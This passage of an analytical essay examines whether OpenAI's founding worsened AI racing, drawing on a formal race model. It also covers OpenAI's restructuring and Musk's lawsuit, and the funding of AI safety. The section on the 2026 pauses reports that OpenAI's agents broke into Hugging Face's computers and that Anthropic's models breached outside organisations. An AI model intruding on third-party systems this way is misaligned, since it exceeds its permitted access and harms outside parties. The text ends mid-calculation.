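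Yudkowsky's verdict implies that he must think humanity had a substantial chance of survival in 2015, and that cooperation was a large part of the reason, since OpenAI could not have lowered a chance that was already zero. TIME reports that by April 2022 he put the chance at 0%. He also gives little credit for being careful. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then adding, "None of this makes a difference".

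### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI's launch, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of the Future of Humanity Institute modeled how extra competitors might affect safety. In their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

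The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everybody gets 0. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Cutting corners can gain a team at most one point, which is a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 20.

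Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They are then all in the same position and choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. It has no reason to change its safety in either direction when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

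s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With e and µ both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous.

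The formulas in the paper also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

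Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak reduces its safety precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3.

Extra teams nearly always raise the risk. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, where extra teams can make the race safer. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

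Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and to build trust, since lower enmity always reduces the risk. They also found that in a hostile race, the risk rises when teams know how far ahead or behind they are. This counts against Musk's July 2026 proposal that rivals review one another's unreleased models, because the reviews would reveal that information. But they acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to trust a rival, and a review that could block a dangerous release would do more than provide information.

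### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model differ in skill but are equally hostile and equally willing to take risks. OpenAI's defenders would reply that it matters who joins the race. If a third team that takes full precautions whatever the others do is added to the two-team example, it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two have a slightly smaller chance of winning than before, so they lower their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%. A careful newcomer therefore does little good unless it is also much more capable than its rivals. That supports OpenAI's reason for wanting to be at the cutting edge, though a company that has to hurry to get there is no longer taking full precautions.

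In the model, developers also compete in a single race for a single prize, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from a failure that isn't fatal. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, pointed out that developers need some safety for their products to work at all, and another suggested adding a government regulator. A very mild version of one now exists. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily agreeing to let a US government centre test their models.

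The most important omission is what the winner does afterwards. A company that builds AGI safely and uses it to dominate everyone else counts as a success in the model, but that was exactly what OpenAI's founders said they were trying to prevent. Let d be the chance of disaster and m the chance that a winner who avoids disaster misuses its power. Then

P(good outcome) = (1 − d) × (1 − m)

Suppose that Google alone would have had a d of 10% and an m of 40%, making a good outcome 54% likely. If competition raises d to 25% but lowers m to 15%, a good outcome becomes 64% likely, so the counterweight helped. But if Google's m was only 20%, a good outcome was 72% likely without competition, and the counterweight did harm. The answer can depend entirely on how badly Google would have behaved. The published evidence on that is thin, and much of it is Musk's account of his quarrel with Larry Page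 and his low opinion of DeepMind.

### What ChatGPT did to Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA, but had offered the public only limited demonstrations, partly because its executives feared for the company's reputation. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, that April. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research. It put Claude on sale in March 2023.

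Two companies had been holding back chatbots, and both released one within four months of ChatGPT. This is the best evidence that a competitor can make other developers hurry. It is better evidence about products than about AGI, since Google was already training very large models and its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design GPT is based on. But ChatGPT's popularity also attracted the investment that paid for much larger training runs, so it probably brought more capable systems forward too, though nobody can say by how much.

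OpenAI worked as a counterweight in the narrow sense that Google lost its near-monopoly. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that Anthropic was now the leader. By his own account, he was less successful at keeping large companies out of OpenAI. He complained in his 2023 tweet that Microsoft effectively controlled it, which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive both denied.

Musk has drawn a fatalistic conclusion from this. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as saying, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," so a person can be sad about it or "join the club". But even if AGI is inevitable, its date may not be fixed. By Musk's own account, founding OpenAI moved the date, and founding xAI could do the same.

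### Safety methods from OpenAI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used safety method to come out of OpenAI. In an early experiment, published in 2017, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 such choices, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a backflip was. The research team included Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, and DeepMind's Shane Legg.

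The joint research counts against Yudkowsky's claim about cooperation, because the two laboratories were publishing safety work together a year and a half after OpenAI's launch, which he says ruined cooperation. It only partly supports OpenAI's claim about needing the most capable models. The early experiments used simulated robots and old Atari games, which a university could have afforded, although later work applying the method to large language models did require access to such models.

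The method also counts against OpenAI, which used it to turn a program that continued any text into an assistant that follows instructions, making ChatGPT a product people wanted. A contributor to the LessWrong thread also pointed out that OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind. If so, OpenAI deserves credit only for developing the method earlier or in a better form.

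### Each one safer than the last

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk says they had lost trust in Altman, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Amodei presenting Anthropic as a safer version of what came before, much as Musk and Altman once presented OpenAI.

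In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Sebastian Mallaby described how people worried about AI safety have repeatedly started new AI companies. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then wanted OpenAI to be more responsible than DeepMind, Anthropic's founders wanted to be safer than OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after years of public warnings about existential risk. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, one commenter expected market forces to make the company another competitor in the race.

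Anthropic offers the best evidence that a careful company can set norms. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stricter precautions to specific dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months, and xAI followed in 2025. Anthropic has also shown how competition weakens such norms. It had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model, a leader that can see its rivals likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

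### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders had foreseen this problem. In its charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

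In the race model, a team that would gladly help a rival win has zero enmity and therefore takes full precautions. The promise would thus have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry, at least against rivals it approved of. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI mentioned the clause as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. An essay summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic already qualifies and that OpenAI should give up the race to it. OpenAI could reply that a competitor can have the best model on the market without having a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Nobody agreed in advance on a test for either condition, so the promise could never end up applying.

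The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival that is ahead may no longer be in force. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*, and the promise is not among them. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That is broader than the old promise, because no rival has to be ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, when OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Altman had committed to being open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but his post doesn't mention the old promise.

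In the new principles, Altman also responds differently to the danger of monopoly. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman offers everyone access to powerful AI but says nothing in favour of many competing providers. A single dominant company, which in 2015 might have been Google, could also provide that access.

### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 tested whether a leading developer would slow down while its rivals carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached outside organisations, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After more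 incidents in September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

These pauses refute the simplest version of the racing argument, that no leading company can ever stop. OpenAI gave up a flagship release, which must have been expensive, and its rivals did not wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

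The race model is consistent with some restraint, because a disaster also hurts the company that causes it. OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked an outside company, and people could sue OpenAI or stop buying its products over the attack. The pause shows that a company will pause to avoid harm that others can trace to it. It is weaker evidence about a risk that all developers create together, because each would bear only part of the blame. Stronger evidence would be a company staying paused while a competitor overtook it, or its competitors pausing as well.

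Both sides can also cite the calls for a slowdown. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, so a careful company at the frontier had influenced its largest rival, as the counterweight argument predicts. But each new company adds to the number that must agree to the coordinated slowdown Amodei also wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though they don't show one another unreleased models. xAI is not a member of the forum.

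### What could be estimated

Historians could estimate some of the counterfactuals fairly well. They could compare Bard's launch date with the chatbot release date in Google's internal plans from the autumn of 2022 to see how much ChatGPT changed the timing. Anthropic's founders could say whether they would have started a company together without first working together at OpenAI. Historians could also check whether other groups were close to inventing the same safety methods.

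Nobody can observe whether DeepMind and the safety researchers of 2015 would have kept cooperating for ten years without a rival, or what Google would have done with AGI if it had had no competitors. The argument between Yudkowsky and the founders depends mostly on these two questions, so better data on chatbots would narrow their disagreement but not end it.

Evidence that managers shortened safety tests because a competitor was about to launch would weaken the case for new companies. The case against them would be weaker if Google had planned a similar release for early 2023 anyway, or if a company adopted a burdensome precaution because a careful rival did so first, and kept it after falling behind. Most of the relevant records are private.

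## Can a promise to benefit humanity be enforced? OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

A new competitor reduces the danger of misuse only if it would use its power better than the company it displaces. OpenAI's founders had a legal reason to expect that OpenAI would, because a nonprofit has to pursue the purpose in its founding documents, and OpenAI's was to benefit humanity. By the spring of 2026, however, the nonprofit controlled a company worth about $852 billion, whose investors expected a return. Musk asked a federal court to find that this arrangement broke a binding promise. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had already negotiated with OpenAI over how much control the nonprofit had to keep.

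### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer its staff a share of the profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, but its founders thought AGI might make it so.

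Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Of this, $10 billion came in a single deal in 2023. Musk's lawyers later stressed that the deal also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

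On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but standing by its decision might have left it in control of a company with hardly any employees. Fortune (2025) reported that investors told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money again.

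OpenAI then planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions", but by then it had given up the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

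OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first.

| Structure | Does the nonprofit control the business? | Limit on investors' returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit laboratory, 2015 | There is no separate business | No investors |
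| Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019 | Yes | 100 times their money for the first investors |
| Plan of 2024, abandoned | No | None |
| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | Yes, by choosing its directors | None |

### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. A quarter of a company's ordinary shares would not normally give anyone control of it. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, whose holder alone appoints the directors and can also remove them. Jennings and Bonta made this a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. Their other main conditions, set out in Jennings's announcement and in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), were these:

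- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits. Directors of a public benefit corporation would ordinarily weigh the two against each other.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
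- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, the loss of its right to choose directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

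These are much stronger than a mission statement, because Bonta can take a dispute over his agreement to a court in San Francisco. But they depend heavily on the nonprofit's board. Within a year, only two of its directors, including Kolter, had to be people who were not on the company's board. The others could therefore be supervising their own decisions. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on where their duties lie, which the company's compliance officer helps to provide. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal looks like an exception, though it lasted only five days.

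Under Bonta's agreement, the nonprofit's board can also surrender its control by giving up the Class N shares. Bonta would have three weeks' notice and could go to court, but the agreement doesn't give him a veto.

Bonta's agreement requires OpenAI to publish its charter, and Jennings announced that the company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. One of those principles is a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. Altman left that promise out of his new list of principles in April 2026, and an attorney general could reasonably ask OpenAI whether it still holds. But the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before amending the charter.

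### Who may sue on behalf of humanity

A charitable trust arises when someone gives assets for a charitable purpose and the recipient must use them for that purpose. If a woman gives a library $1 million on the condition that it buys children's books, the library may not spend the money on a car park. If she attaches no condition, the library can spend the money on anything a library may properly do, including a car park.

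The children would lose most if the library broke the condition, but no particular child has a right to the books. In such cases the law usually relies on the state's attorney general to sue. Jennings's office says she represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, which it takes to be "all of humanity". If any beneficiary could sue, a nonprofit with eight billion of them could face constant lawsuits.

Donors traditionally have little standing to sue, because after making a gift they have no more legal interest in it than anyone else. Courts have made exceptions, particularly for donors who attached conditions to their gifts. US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's claims go to trial, so she evidently didn't think being a donor barred him from suing.

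This left Musk with more to prove than an attorney general, who could have relied on the duty that OpenAI's directors owe to the nonprofit's mission regardless of who funded it. Musk had to show that his own $38 million had come with a condition, and he could have failed to do so even if OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### Musk's claims

Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, after dropping an earlier case in California state court. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

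Musk's best evidence of a condition on his donations was from 2015. Altman had asked him for $30 million over five years. Before giving any money, Musk answered that they had to discuss governance, because he was wary of paying for a project that might later take the wrong direction. Within weeks Altman reassured him that he had a "pure play" nonprofit in mind. But in this exchange neither man specified what would count as the wrong direction, or what would happen to Musk's money if OpenAI went that way.

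Gonzalez Rogers had read similar emails before the trial, when Musk asked her to block the restructuring. She found them "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" and refused his request, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

To show a breach, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company and left the nonprofit a shell. Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. They said Altman owned more than $1.65 billion in shares of companies that had made deals with OpenAI. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about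 an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was now one of the richest charities in the world, with a stake in the company worth roughly $200 billion. Whether that is an adequate answer depends on what the nonprofit was for. The stake leaves it far better able to make grants, but if it was set up as a laboratory to keep AGI out of commercial hands, its shares can't make up for failing to do that.

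### $134 billion or $150 billion

Reports differ on how much money was at stake. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. Michigan Public reported that the court could have made OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $150 billion, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk demanded the same amount. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites CNBC for a maximum of $180 billion. The $134 billion is one expert's estimate, while the larger figures are totals for the whole demand. None of these outlets explains how the totals were calculated, so the exact reason for the gap is unclear.

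Musk asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the for-profit structure. Giving up the money is a good answer to the suspicion that he was suing to get richer, but it does little to rebut OpenAI's complaint that he was suing to damage a competitor, because xAI would have benefited from the other remedies.

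### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly argued that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. One of its lawyers told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. His own plans in 2017 to run a for-profit OpenAI supported this argument, since he could hardly have believed that his donations ruled one out. His partners gave him assurances when those plans collapsed, but he had already donated much of the money by then.

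OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deals he objected to, so nobody could have misused the money in 2023. Wazzan based his calculation on the opposite assumption, that the donations had paid for the early research and therefore for part of everything that grew out of it. A court would have had to choose between these positions before awarding anything.

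Finally, OpenAI attacked Musk's motives. He had incorporated xAI about 17 months before he filed the federal suit, and OpenAI cited his efforts to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. It accused him of having "unclean hands", a defence against people who ask a court for fairness after acting unfairly themselves.

A bad motive for suing would not make a broken promise acceptable, but it points to a problem with leaving enforcement to private parties. Suing a company of OpenAI's size is expensive, and competitors are among the few who can afford it and would profit from winning.

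### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Judges decide breach of trust claims, so she would make the final decision herself.

Musk testified first, for three days. He told the jurors that the case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI to be under any one person's control, and that he felt Musk had abandoned them. Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified, and Toner and McCauley explained why they had dismissed Altman. Musk's side used Toner and McCauley's account to argue that Altman was dishonest and no longer served the mission.

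Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence about it or arguing it at length. When some jurors asked about AI safety, she did not let the lawyers answer. With the jury out of the room, she called the whole trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit competitor. She said there might one day be a federal trial about whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial".

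Her ruling was sensible because the claims concerned property and promises. It also meant that three weeks of testimony about a mission to benefit humanity included very little on whether OpenAI was fulfilling it.

### A verdict on timing

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and had a verdict by 10:23. They decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Wazzan was an hour into his testimony on remedies when the clerk interrupted.

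Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He sued in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew or should have known about the breach before August 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2022 for the second claim and November 2021 for the third. Those dates fit a two-year limit for unjust enrichment and a three-year limit for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added a few months after filing suit.

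OpenAI argued that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Altman had sent Musk the announcement that March. If the three years began then, they ended in March 2022, more than two years before Musk sued. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until the Microsoft deal removed the limits on profit. If the three years began in January 2023, he had until January 2026 to sue. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the claims as late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she thought a jury should hear them.

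Musk's evidence of a promise made it harder for him to argue that he had sued in time. The more clearly the founders had promised a pure nonprofit, the more obvious the breach in 2019, and the sooner he should have sued. He had to argue that a for-profit company with capped returns was tolerable in 2019 and that OpenAI broke the promise only later. But a donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to show, because the nonprofit controlled the company and it had not yet made anybody rich. Any donor who watches a charity change gradually faces the same choice between suing too early to show much harm and suing too late.

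Jurors were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found the claims late, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft helped. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, said substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims. Two days later she adopted the verdict in a written order.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt overstated what they found. The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, which reflects on his credibility, but they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

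### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as calling Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf".

He had no automatic right to appeal yet, because other parts of the case were unfinished and there was no final judgment. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case to 10 August 2026, reports that she had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. As of December 2026 there was no public sign that he had appealed.

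An appeal would be difficult. The question of when someone should have noticed a breach is one of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond points out that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would have to review the judge's own findings, so Musk could not win just by showing that the jury had made a mistake.

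The unresolved parts of the lawsuit include Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained competition, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the competition claims could succeed in a field with such "fierce competition", but asked for fuller arguments. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

Musk's companies have two other cases against OpenAI, which are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets by hiring its staff. A San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal the secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The second, an antitrust suit in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the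 iPhone, is due to go to trial in March 2027.

### Promises that a court can enforce

OpenAI's mission is hard for a court to enforce because OpenAI has never specified what "benefits all of humanity" should be measured against. Narrower promises are much easier to enforce. A court can find out whether the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, or whether managers released a model after the safety committee told them to stop. Jennings and Bonta turned parts of the mission into promises of this kind, but OpenAI could keep all of them and still build something that leaves most people worse off.

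Donors can do something similar while they still have leverage. Musk relied on emails, but because he paid in instalments, he could have demanded a signed agreement that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and hand its assets to another charity if it did not. That would have settled whether his donations were conditional and made clear when the time limit for suing began. But a strict condition might also have kept OpenAI too small to matter, as Musk's own warnings about money in 2018 suggest.

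The two attorneys general achieved more than Musk did, since OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. Jennings says she opened her review because of news about that plan, so she would probably have acted without Musk's lawsuit, though the publicity may have helped.

But public officials have interests besides humanity's. Bonta's agreement opens with several clauses about jobs, economic growth and tax revenue in California, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters there. He and Jennings answer to the voters of two American states. The agreement also applies only to Bonta's office and OpenAI, so a donor or employee who thinks OpenAI has broken it can do little except complain to him.

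The 21 days' notice addresses the problem that defeated Musk, because the state will hear of a major change before it happens rather than several years later. The requirement covers changes to the mission and to control of the company. If OpenAI left both unchanged but gradually became less careful about what it released, it would not have to notify anyone under that clause.

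## Who pays for the field now, and what donors' money does to it

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is becoming one of the largest donors to AI safety. It gave the field nothing in 2025 and may give about $250 million in 2026. Musk's 2015 pledge of $10 million paid for most of the field's first grant competition, and the largest funder now commits that much about every four days.

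### The main funders

That funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

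Its staff think AI may transform the world within a few years and expect other donors to bring a lot of new money. They want organisations to grow now so that they can use that money well. Their largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, will start Resolution, an alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, is to get more than $70 million over two years.

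| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | About $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | About $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million |
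| Smaller funds | About $19 million | About $30 million |
| Total | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion |

Most of the figures for 2026 are rough. The estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, doubles the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, including medical research, and had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer. The share that will go to AI safety is a guess. The table also counts some money twice, because large funders give to smaller ones. A commitment may cover several years, so researchers will not spend $1.8 billion in 2026.

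The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn, like Musk, first became worried about superhuman AI as an early investor in DeepMind. In 2025 the fund recommended grants to 89 organisations, and about 86% of the money was for AI. Tallinn favours technical research as well as efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

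A few funders often support the same groups. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

### Governments and companies

Governments spend less than the largest donors. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, has said its budget is about £66 million a year. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers to which companies and charities contributed. Irving was the institute's chief scientist before he started Resolution, whose grant is nearly twice the institute's yearly budget.

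AI companies don't publish how much they spend on their safety teams, and any figure would depend on whether it included work that also helped sell chatbots, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Promises about resources are also hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, led by a new team, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

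The companies have given little to outside researchers through their joint fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several charities and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at over $10 million, about what Musk alone pledged in 2015.

### How small the field still is

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each. This method easily misses academics who spend part of their time on the subject, and the total depends on which company employees count as safety researchers.

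The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, using software to classify papers in a large database. The observatory defined safety broadly, so research on superintelligence would have been a smaller share.

The field looks smaller still next to industrial investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned about $725 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing the donors' totals by these figures gives

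2025: $0.5 billion ÷ $410 billion = 0.12%

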